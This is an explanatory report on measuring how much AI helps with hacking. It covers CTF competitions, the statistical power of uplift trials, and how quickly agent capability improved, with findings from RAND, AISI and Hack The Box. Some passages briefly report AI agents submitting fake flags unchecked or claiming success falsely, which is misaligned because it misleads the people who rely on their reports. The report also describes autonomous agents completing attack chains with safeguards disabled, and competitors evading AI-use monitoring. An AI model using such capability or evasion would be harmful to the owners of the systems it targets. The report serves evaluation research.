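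Students in Tompkins and colleagues' study seem much less dependent, with only 3.5% of queries asking for a solution. Part of the difference is that this figure counts queries rather than conversations. If a student asks nine ordinary questions and then requests the answer, only a tenth of the queries ask for a solution, but the conversation still includes a request for one. The share of conversations with such a request was 25.8% for the reactive style and 11.8% for the proactive style. The tutor was also designed to withhold answers, which gave students less reason to ask for them.

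CSAW's 2025 programme also included a class for beginners, in which 29 students formed 18 teams and spent five weeks building agents to solve five challenges. The organisers chose challenges they knew ChatGPT could solve. All 18 teams made a valid submission, and 17 built a simple agent that tried an action, read the result and tried again. The students may have learned a lot about building agents but less about the software flaws their agents exploited. The organisers did not test either kind of knowledge, but plan to add tests before and after future competitions.

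## Comparing AI-assisted and human-only teams in open competitions

Every team in CSAW's 2025 comparison used AI, so the organisers could not see how teams did without it. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online competition in November 2025, included teams with and without AI. It had 36 challenges across nine subjects and four difficulty levels.

AI agents had done well against people before NeuroGrid. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two open competitions in which AI teams ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams and the top 10% of about 8,000. Five days before NeuroGrid, an autonomous system won a four-hour contest at Florida State University with 215 points to the runner-up's 205, according to *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026). Those events set AI systems against people, whereas Hack The Box presented NeuroGrid as a measure of what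 AI adds to a security team.

### Who entered NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran two parallel events with the same challenges, one for AI agents and one for people. In all, 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI teams registered. The results in its March 2026 report, *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (also titled *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*), cover only the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

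A "team" could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the player diemoeve describes entering the human event alone and finishing in the top four. A security company, Alias Robotics, won the AI event. The company's own account, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent built around a specialised in-house model, with other companies' models as support. The agent solved 15 challenges in the first hour and captured 41 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one).

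People in the AI teams supervised their agents, but how much they helped varied. 0ca, who came fifth, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025) solving nothing by hand and mostly restarting agents that had given up. But 0ca also describes solving five challenges in a more interactive phase labelled "human-in-the-loop".

### How Hack The Box calculated its ratios

| Measure | AI teams | Human-only teams | AI result divided by human result |
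|---|---|---|---|
| Active teams that solved at least one challenge | 73.3% | 46% | 1.6 |
| Solve rate among teams with at least one solved challenge | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Average of the ratios for each challenge, all active teams | | | 3.2 |
| The same, top 25% of each group | | | 2.84 |
| The same, top 10% of each group | | | 2.3 |
| The same, top 5% of each group | | | 1.69 |
| Challenges solved by the best team | 32 | 36 | 0.9 |

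The 73.3% figure may be off by one team. Hack The Box says that 87 of the 120 AI teams solved at least one challenge, which is 72.5%, while 88 teams would be 73.3%. The company's press release attributes the 16% solve rate to "top human-only teams", but the briefing applies it to all human-only teams that had solved at least one challenge.

Hack The Box calculated the ratio of 3.2 by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaging the results across challenges. This stops popular challenges from dominating, but it gives great weight to challenges that very few teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high. At NeuroGrid, multiplying the first two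 rows of the table gives overall solve rates of about 20% for active AI teams and 7% for active human-only teams, a ratio of about 2.7.

Averaging ratios also favours whichever group is in the numerator. If AI teams do twice as well as people on one challenge and half as well on another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. These average 1.25, which suggests a 25% AI advantage where there is none. Dividing the human rates by the AI rates would give people the same false advantage.

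For the elite figure, Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group. If it ranked only active teams, that left about 48 human-only teams and six AI teams, and the six probably included those of Alias Robotics and 0ca. The briefing has no confidence intervals, and a ratio based on six teams could easily have been quite different with other entrants.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. This comparison favours the human-only group, which was larger and so more likely to include an exceptional team. If the two groups had been equally able, the best of the 1,078 active teams would still have been human-only about 89% of the time. All 120 AI teams failed on the same three challenges, which is better evidence of a limit in the agents of late 2025. Two of these challenges involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs and the third was about blockchain.

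Hack The Box also compares the groups by challenge difficulty, with ratios of 2.40 on very easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. The company concludes from this that employers should give AI to mid-career staff first, but the briefing contains no data on participants' careers, and the difficulty of a challenge doesn't measure career stage. In percentage points, the gap was larger on very easy challenges (42.6% against 19.1%) than on easy ones (20.1% against 5.9%). The ratios by subject, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, are based on an average of four challenges each.

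### Conflicting results on speed

Hack The Box compared median times among the teams that solved each challenge and found that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. Lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, which the company attributes to agents getting stuck in loops without strong oversight. Help Net Security, however, reported that AI teams were slightly slower on average across all teams that solved challenges. Both overall results could be right if one is a median and the other a mean, because a few very slow solves raise a mean much more than a median.

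These times cover only successful teams, so they have the same weakness as RAND's speed figures. Agents can also appear faster because they can work on many challenges at once. 0ca began by spreading the challenges over six machines. Suppose four challenges would each take a person or an agent two hours. A person doing them one at a time finishes them after two, four, six and eight hours, an average of five. Four copies of an agent finish all of them after two hours. If the clock starts when the competition opens, the agent appears 2.5 times as fast, although it spent just as long on each challenge. Hack The Box does not say when its clock started.

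### Why the ratios do not measure uplift

Teams in NeuroGrid chose which of the two events to enter, and the events probably attracted different people, although Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid "the largest controlled comparison" of its kind. To enter the AI event, a team had to connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools. 0ca had to modify existing software to do this. The AI event also offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams, and Alias Robotics had a product to promote.

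The human event may have attracted more casual visitors. Of its 958 active teams, 517 solved nothing. If half of those joined only out of curiosity, excluding them would raise the share of human-only teams that solved a challenge from 46% to 63%. The AI event may have had casual visitors too, but having to set up an agent probably deterred many others.

Self-selection can make AI appear to help teams even when it has no effect. In a hypothetical competition, 200 skilled teams each solve half the challenges, 800 beginner teams each solve a tenth, and using AI doesn't change any team's score. If 40% of the skilled teams but only 5% of the beginner teams choose to use AI, the AI group has 80 skilled teams and 40 beginner teams, while the human-only group has 120 skilled teams and 760 beginner teams. The AI group then solves an average of about 37% of the challenges, compared with about 15% for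 the human-only group.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI | Solve rate without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 36.7% | 15.5% | 2.4 |
| Top 25% of each group | 50% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
| Top 10% of each group | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

If beginners are concentrated in the human-only group, even a useless AI can appear to more than double the solve rate. This apparent advantage shrinks when only higher-ranked teams are compared, because the beginners are excluded. Hack The Box found a similar decline and attributed it to elite participants already having the skills AI provides. That may be true, but self-selection could account for part of the decline and part of the 3.2 ratio. If weaker teams were instead more likely to choose AI, the ratios would understate its benefit.

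Hack The Box could have reduced the problem by comparing teams with similar results in its earlier competitions. Randomly assigning AI to some of the teams willing to work with or without it would have been better still.

People also supervised the agents, and NeuroGrid did not test them without supervision. A company that gave the same agent to its own staff could therefore get a very different result.

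Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing urges employers to pay for AI-assisted training and teach staff to direct agents. That interest is no reason to doubt its counts of solved challenges, but it may have influenced which figures it emphasized. The 3.2 ratio and the 4.1 speed-up are on the cover, and the method behind them is in a short note at the end.

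### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark is an annual competition for companies' security teams. The 2026 event ran from 15 to 20 May and allowed up to 30 people per team. Hack The Box published its analysis, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, on 26 August.

Fifty-four teams registered a total of 93 accounts for AI agents, and 46 of them were active. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th. Agent accounts were 2.7% of those registered and earned 4.6% of the points.

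Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* concludes that the people who least needed help were the ones who brought agents, which would be the kind of self-selection in the invented example. But the teams were ranked after the competition, so the agents may have helped those teams reach the top. Hack The Box says the association does not prove that agents improved performance. The points credited to agents do not show whether agents helped either, because a person could submit a flag that an AI had found.

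Hack The Box's rules let every team use AI to summarise code, write scripts and suggest ideas, so the teams without an agent account cannot be treated as a human-only group. The rules did not allow fully or partly autonomous solving, so it is unclear what the registered agents were doing. At most, the event allows a comparison between teams that registered an agent and teams that may have used AI in other ways.

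The analysis also includes changes over three years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve after the event opened | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box suggests that AI was a leading cause of the faster solving, but acknowledges that the challenges, participants and tools also changed and that its data cannot isolate one cause. About 80% of the reduction in time came between 2024 and 2025, while most of the increase in complete solutions came a year later. This difference in timing is a reason to be cautious about attributing both changes to AI, although a single cause would not necessarily affect both measures at the same time.

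### Why a human-only team is hard to verify

A future competition could assign some teams to work without AI, but its organisers would have trouble enforcing this online. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, written by members of a University of Warwick competition programme, explains that a player tempted to cheat weighs the advantage AI would give against the chance and consequences of getting caught. Someone can look over a player's shoulder in a supervised room, but a player at home can use a chatbot with little risk.

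Organisers can look for suspicious behaviour, such as very fast solves, but a strong player may be fast too. Hackers are also unusually good at evading monitoring. They can retype an AI's answers by hand, work offline or wait before submitting a flag. The Warwick researchers therefore recommend using activity data to decide whom to investigate, not as proof.

Asking teams to declare their AI use relies on their honesty and gives them little reason to join the human-only side. KalmarCTF had a separate scoreboard for teams that said they had worked without AI, but offered no prizes for it. RitzSec, an online event, allowed only limited AI use. RitzSec's organisers required written solutions from teams eligible for prizes, interviewed the top teams and looked for invented flags, which people almost never submit. They banned about a hundred teams. Such checks suit a competition that needs to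 give prizes to the right people, but a study of average performance would also have to verify the many teams that were never close to winning.

The Warwick researchers interviewed only three people, so they cannot say how common undeclared AI use is. Results from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, suggest that AI use had become widespread by 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same university, found that the top 50 teams all solved every challenge that year. The median time before anyone solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible cause, but the platform does not record which tools participants use. Some participants disclosed their AI use when appealing against disqualification. Their agents had copied fake flags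 from websites and submitted them unchecked.

Undeclared AI use by human-only teams makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose AI doubles a team's solve rate from 20% to 40%, but half of the supposedly human-only teams secretly use it. The human-only average rises to 30%, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. If strong teams are more likely to do this, the ratio shrinks most among the top teams, which could also explain the decline at NeuroGrid. Hack The Box's briefing does not describe any check that its human-only teams worked without AI. The company wrote in *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (May 2026) that it was still "exploring detection mechanisms".

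Organisers can restrict AI use more easily at in-person events, but they can't rule it out. The UK Cyber Team gave finalists locked-down laptops with copy and paste disabled. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organisers discovered it only by inspecting network traffic. Supervising 958 teams this closely would be very expensive, so a competition with a group that was reliably human-only would probably have to be much smaller than NeuroGrid.

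## How to read a result that is not statistically significant

NeuroGrid had more than a thousand active teams, but they chose for themselves whether to use AI. Meta and RAND made fairer comparisons with far fewer people, and neither found a clear uplift. A non-significant result means only that luck could plausibly have produced a difference as large as the one observed. That can happen because the AI was useless or because the study had too few people to detect a real benefit, so these results don't show that AI failed to help the participants.

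### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the AI has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing that effect. A study's smallest detectable effect is the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting.

The smallest effect a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.80 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study many times. At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of the repeated studies would fall short. For 80% of them to reach the threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger.

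When the same *n* people work with and without AI, the formula is:

smallest detectable change = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual changes, roughly the typical distance between one person's change and the average change.

For two separate groups of *n* people each, with success rates *p₁* without AI and *p₂* with it, the formula is:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*]

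Because of the square root, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

A study that measures the same people twice can need far fewer participants than one with separate groups. If the correlation between people's two scores is 0.5, it needs only a quarter as many in total. Needing fewer participants does not solve the problem of practice and tiredness in Meta's design.

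### Meta's 31 novices

With 31 people, the study has 80% power only if the average change is at least about half a standard deviation (2.80 / √31 = 0.50).

Converting this into phases of an attack requires the standard deviation, which Meta did not publish. If, as in one of the earlier examples, 12 novices completed one more phase with AI, five completed one fewer and 14 stayed the same, the standard deviation would be 0.72 phases. The smallest detectable change would then be 0.36 phases per person, or about 11 phases across the group. That would be a 35% increase on the 32 phases that novices completed without AI, whereas the increase in the trial was seven phases.

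These figures apply to a simple comparison of each person's two scores. Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, so the power of their analysis may have differed somewhat.

### RAND's novices

RAND's summary does not give the number of novices or their baseline success rate, so this example again assumes about 40 people per group and a rise from 20% to 38% on the easiest chain. Under those assumptions, the interval around the 18-point uplift that Aguirre and colleagues reported is roughly −2 to 38 points.

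With groups of 40 and a starting rate of 20%, the smallest detectable uplift is about 28 points, a rise from 20% to 48%. Even if the true uplift were 18 points, a repeat of the trial would have only a 44% chance of producing a significant result. The number of people needed for 80% power comes from rearranging the formula:

*n* per group = 2.80² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96

That is 192 novices, more than the 157 people of all skill levels in the trial. Detecting smaller effects takes many more participants. If half of the technical participants succeeded without AI, RAND would have needed about 1,560 people per group to detect the 5-percentage-point uplift reported for them.

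Low statistical power is common in this field. The median sample among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people. A trial of that size with two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rise reached about 44%.

Researchers can also gain statistical power by recruiting people who are more alike, because their scores vary less. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed did this, but their samples then represented fewer kinds of people.

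### Floor effects

Statistical power is lowest when almost nobody completes a task, as in the last phase of Meta's study and on RAND's harder chains.

Suppose that 1% of people can complete a task without AI and 3% can with it, so the AI triples the success rate. In a trial with 40 people per group, there is a 20% chance that nobody in either group succeeds. If nobody succeeds without AI, at least six of the 40 AI users must succeed for a standard exact test to give a significant result. A trial would need about 765 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

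A biology trial shows how little we can learn about the effect of AI when few people in either group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

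The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. In percentage points, the same counts give an interval from about −9 to +6, so the trial provides good evidence against a 10-point gain, but not against a doubling of a low success rate. Whether a 10-point gain or a doubling matters more depends on how many people would attempt the task outside the experiment.

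Whether a floor effect occurs also depends on the tools people have. Sperisen and colleagues later tested AI agents that solved RAND's harder challenges, so the near-zero difference on those challenges applied to one way of using AI and did not show that AI could not solve them.

### Partial-progress scores

Researchers can recover some information from a hard task by recording how far each person got.

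Hong and colleagues tried this in two ways. They had registered an easier milestone for each task in advance, and the AI group did better on all of these except the one for virus production. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. According to a statistical model of how far people progressed, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The main result, four successes with AI against five without, had shown no sign of a benefit.

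The 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. If the AI group happened to include a few extra determined people, it would be ahead at nearly every step.

Partial scores also measure something less important than success. In the cell-culture task, participants had to grow cells and transfer them to fresh containers. Full success required three transfers in a row with more than 85% alive, while the milestone required only one, with more than 70% alive. Someone who reaches the milestone may still be far from producing anything.

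Early activity can be especially misleading. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the correct materials at similar rates. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A score that gave a point for placing an order would have counted the earlier requests as uplift. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning, the task that depended on those sequences.

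The same caution applies to Meta's phases. A person who has listed the services on a machine has completed one of four phases but cannot yet do anything to it. Partial scores are most convincing when the researchers choose the steps before collecting data, also report full completions, and can show that people who reach the later steps often go on to finish.

### When luck favours the AI

Luck can also make an AI look more helpful than it is, and this becomes more likely as researchers compare more outcomes, skill levels and tasks.

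The simplest remedy for running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, each result must have a p-value below 0.0125 instead of 0.05. Wan and colleagues applied this correction to their survey. The correction makes false positives rarer but lowers the power of every test, so it is better for researchers to choose one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

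Among all participants in the biology trial, 69% of those with AI succeeded at the cell-culture task, compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The second result is below the usual threshold, but Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks, and it would not pass a Bonferroni correction for four. They also tested only for differences in the AI's favour. Testing for differences in either direction would roughly double both p-values.

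RAND's encouraging figures for novices need the same caution. Suppose researchers test a useless AI on ten independent outcomes, each with a standard error of 10 points, about the same as in the RAND example. The largest of the ten estimates would average about 15 points in the AI's favour, and at least one would reach 18 points about 31% of the time. With only two outcomes, that chance would be about 7%. RAND's summary does not give the number of comparisons. It was reasonable to highlight the easiest chain, though, because a large difference could hardly have appeared on the others.

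Aguirre and colleagues report three signs that novices gained more than technical participants or gained mainly at the start: the 18-point uplift, the faster completion times and the strong results on the opening questions. Because all three come from the same people, they are not independent evidence. If chance had placed the more capable novices in the AI group, all three results would probably have improved together.

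Small studies also tend to overstate the effect when they do find a significant one. With 40 people per group and a starting rate of 20%, the observed difference must be roughly 20 points to be significant. If the true uplift were 10 points, fewer than one in five such studies would reach that threshold, and those that did would report about double the true effect or more. In the reverse-engineering experiment by Basque and colleagues, novices' understanding rate nearly doubled with AI. That increase may be overstated for the same reason, even if the benefit is real.

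### A rule for stating a null result

A report of a non-significant result should include three things:

1. the estimated effect and its confidence interval
2. the smallest effect that would matter for the decision at hand
3. whether the interval excludes an effect of that size.

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended estimating how much AI helped instead of only testing whether it did. The expert also suggested that researchers record in advance what different results would mean in the real world. Otherwise, they could look at the interval around their estimate and then set the threshold for concern just above its upper end, which would make almost any study look reassuring.

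There is no agreed threshold for how much uplift matters in hacking. A 10-percentage-point uplift would mean 100 extra successes in every 1,000 attempts, which would matter for most kinds of attack. For a rare attack that could shut down a hospital or a power grid, even 1 point might matter. The table uses 10 points as an example.

| 95% interval for the uplift | Statistically significant? | Reasonable conclusion |
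|---|---|---|
| −3 to +4 points | No | Any uplift is probably too small to matter |
| −2 to +38 points | No | The study cannot settle the question |
| +1 to +6 points | Yes | AI helps, but probably by less than the amount that matters |
| +12 to +30 points | Yes | AI helps enough to matter |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the first is reassuring, and getting a result like it takes a large trial. If 20% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point uplift.

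Hong and colleagues nearly follow the rule. They combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They wrote that effects above 2.62 were probably ruled out. They made this calculation after seeing the data, and it assumes that other laboratory tasks resemble these five. But readers can see which effects remain possible, including a benefit large enough to worry a government.

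#### Meta's claims

Wan and colleagues' description of the uplift as "negligible" fails the rule, because they gave neither an interval nor a threshold.

The published totals show that no interval could have supported the word for novices. The 31 novices completed seven more phases in total with AI, and because people complete whole phases, the gain must have varied between them. It varied least if seven novices each completed one more phase and the other 24 stayed the same. The 95% interval for the total gain would then run from about 2 to 12 phases. If twelve novices had each completed one more phase and five had each completed one fewer, it would run from about −1 to 15. Any combination with more variation than the first would have an upper limit above 12 phases, and a gain of 12 would be a 37% increase on what novices completed without AI.

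A defensible summary is that novices completed 39 phases with Llama 3 and 32 without it, that the difference was not significant, and that the study could not rule out an increase of a third. This comparison also combines the effect of the AI with the effect of working in the second hour. Wan and colleagues did not publish the number of phases experts completed, so readers cannot check whether "negligible" is justified for that group.

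#### RAND's claims

Aguirre and colleagues worded their finding more carefully, reporting "limited evidence of uplift" in completing a whole operation. That is accurate, but it does not mean the trial showed that the uplift was small. On the assumed figures, the interval for novices on the easiest chain is −2 to 38 points, which includes both zero and the 10-point threshold, so the trial would not settle whether AI helps them enough to matter.

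The results on the harder chains don't settle the question either. If one of 40 AI users had finished a chain and none of the 40 people without AI had, a confidence interval suited to such small counts would run from about −6.5 to +13 percentage points, which would rule out a 20-point uplift but not a 10-point one.

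## How quickly the findings went out of date

RAND's clearest finding was that hardly anyone could complete the harder attack chains, with or without AI. That finding was already out of date when RAND published it. On 25 June 2026, four weeks after publication, Sperisen and colleagues reported that AI agents had solved all of the trial's challenges.

### RAND's retest

All four researchers on the retest had also worked on the trial. They gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the trial's participants had eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to get around hung processes.

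| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the trial, come out |
| September 2025 | The trial begins |
| January 2026 | The trial ends |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Date to which the retest's assessment of AI capabilities applies |
| 28 May 2026 | RAND publishes the trial |
| 25 June 2026 | RAND publishes the retest |

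Opus 4.6 had been on sale for 16 weeks when RAND published the trial. If RAND ran the agents in April, it had the new results by then, but its summary does not mention them. Someone who read only that summary could reasonably have concluded that most people still couldn't carry out these attacks, even with AI.

### What the retest proves

The retest showed that an agent available to the public in early 2026 could carry out these attacks without expert instructions. It did not measure uplift, because it had no novice participants and no control group.

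Sperisen and colleagues go further and write that people without hacking expertise can now solve all the challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible, given how simple the prompts were, but no one without that expertise took part. The researchers who ran the agents knew the challenges and could recognise a finished attack. A novice might mistake a hung process for a slow one, or believe an agent that wrongly claimed success. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would still find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help.

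In at least one case, a model built on another model's progress on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems where someone has only partly cleaned up an earlier break-in. The head start also weakens the retest, because the trial's participants didn't have one. If the first model had already solved the challenge, the result still holds for that model, but if it had got stuck, the two models solved the challenge between them and perhaps neither could have done so alone. Resetting the target before each run would have prevented the problem.

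RAND's summary does not give the number of attempts, so the agents' reliability is also uncertain. If the agents tried each of the three chains once and succeeded every time, their true success rate could still be only 37%. An agent with that rate would succeed on all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

A small trial could test whether novices can do the same. Suppose no novices complete a harder chain without AI, while 60% complete it with Claude Code. A trial with ten novices in each group would then have about an 83% chance of producing a significant result.

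### Three causes of ageing

A trial's results can go out of date because models improve, people switch from chatbots to agents, or people get better at using AI. RAND's two studies cannot separate the effects of the first two causes, because RAND changed the models and the way people used them at the same time.

| | Chatbot used by participants | Agent run by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | No test |
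| 2026 models | No test | Solved every challenge |

Filling the two empty cells would show how much each change contributed. RAND could fill one cheaply by running an agent with the models from the original trial.

Better models clearly account for some of the progress in this field. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models working as agents on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same budget.

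The agent software matters too, since it made a fourfold difference to one Claude model's results at William & Mary. Claude Code was available before RAND's trial began. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes an Anthropic researcher who entered hacking competitions with Claude's chatbot and Claude Code when Sonnet 3.7 was the company's most advanced model. He started with picoCTF by pasting in the first challenge word for word, and Claude finished in the top 3%. An agent using 2025 models might have solved some of RAND's harder chains at the time of the trial. If so, the trial found a limit of chatbots rather than of AI in general.

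Other evidence suggests that switching to an agent would not have been enough in 2025. In a Hack The Box competition that April, autonomous AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). But people did far better than the AI teams on the final challenges, which, like RAND's chains, required several steps.

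The effect of users' growing skill is the hardest to estimate. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which more and more software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This shows that people have become more attached to AI, but it does not prove that they have become better at using it. Newer models may also require less skill. Rodriguez and colleagues studied the advice that models had given in the 2025 biology trial and found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did.

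RAND could test the effect of practice with AI by repeating the trial with new participants and the old chatbots. If the new participants did better with AI than the original ones, while the new control group did only as well as the original control group, practice would be a likely explanation.

### How old the main results are

In the table, "same" means that newer AI attempted the original study's tasks, and "similar" means that it attempted different but comparable ones.

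| Study | Newest AI in the study | Data collection | Publication | Results with newer AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (Meta) | Llama 3 405B, July 2024 | Before the model's release | 2024 | Similar: AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy Hack The Box challenges in April 2025 |
| Basque and colleagues | Models from mid-2024 | Mid-2024 or later | February 2026 | Same: three 2026 models, working alone, scored close to the ten best people |
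| Tompkins and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Spring 2025 | 2026 | Similar: Claude finished in the top 3% of picoCTF |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | September 2025 or later | 2026 | No known retest with newer models |
| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND) | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 | May 2026 | Same: agents using 2026 models solved every challenge |
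| Hack The Box (NeuroGrid) | Agents from late 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | Similar: the best human team still beat the best AI team in May 2026 |

Only the RAND and reverse-engineering studies have a retest on the original tasks. The other comparisons are less direct. For example, the easy Hack The Box challenges took one step each, while Meta's participants had to complete four phases to take over a machine. The two best AI teams at Hack The Box's events may also have had very different software and supervisors, so comparing them is a poor way to measure how much the models had improved.

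An original result still holds for the people and tools in the study, even where a retest exists. Novices in the reverse-engineering experiment did understand programs faster with 2024 models. The retest only makes it unsafe to assume they would gain the same amount today.

### How fast models improved on their own

The best evidence about the pace of change comes from tests of models working alone. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and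 GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had reached time horizons of about three hours.

These doubling times give a rough idea of how much publication delays matter. The newest models in RAND's trial were almost ten months old when RAND published the results. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly tripled by then. The newest models in the reverse-engineering experiment were about 19 months old at publication, long enough for a tenfold increase. Time-horizon tests don't include anyone using the model, so a tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in uplift.

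Letting a model use more tokens can improve its results as much as waiting for a better model. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, its time horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent pace of progress, an increase of that size would take about ten months. Similarly, on AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no extra technical skill. A test with a low token limit can therefore understate what a model could already do.

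In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, using a stricter time horizon that requires success 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the test, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to measure them properly. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

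Progress on the 32-step network was just as fast. In the comparison of seven models that ended with Opus 4.6, the best single run completed 22 steps. In tests reported in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

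| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a run | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a run | $429 | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours, which was its fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had spent five months building the test network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

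The test was easier than AISI intended and easier than a real attack would be. A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test models from both outside and inside the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure is still good evidence of progress.

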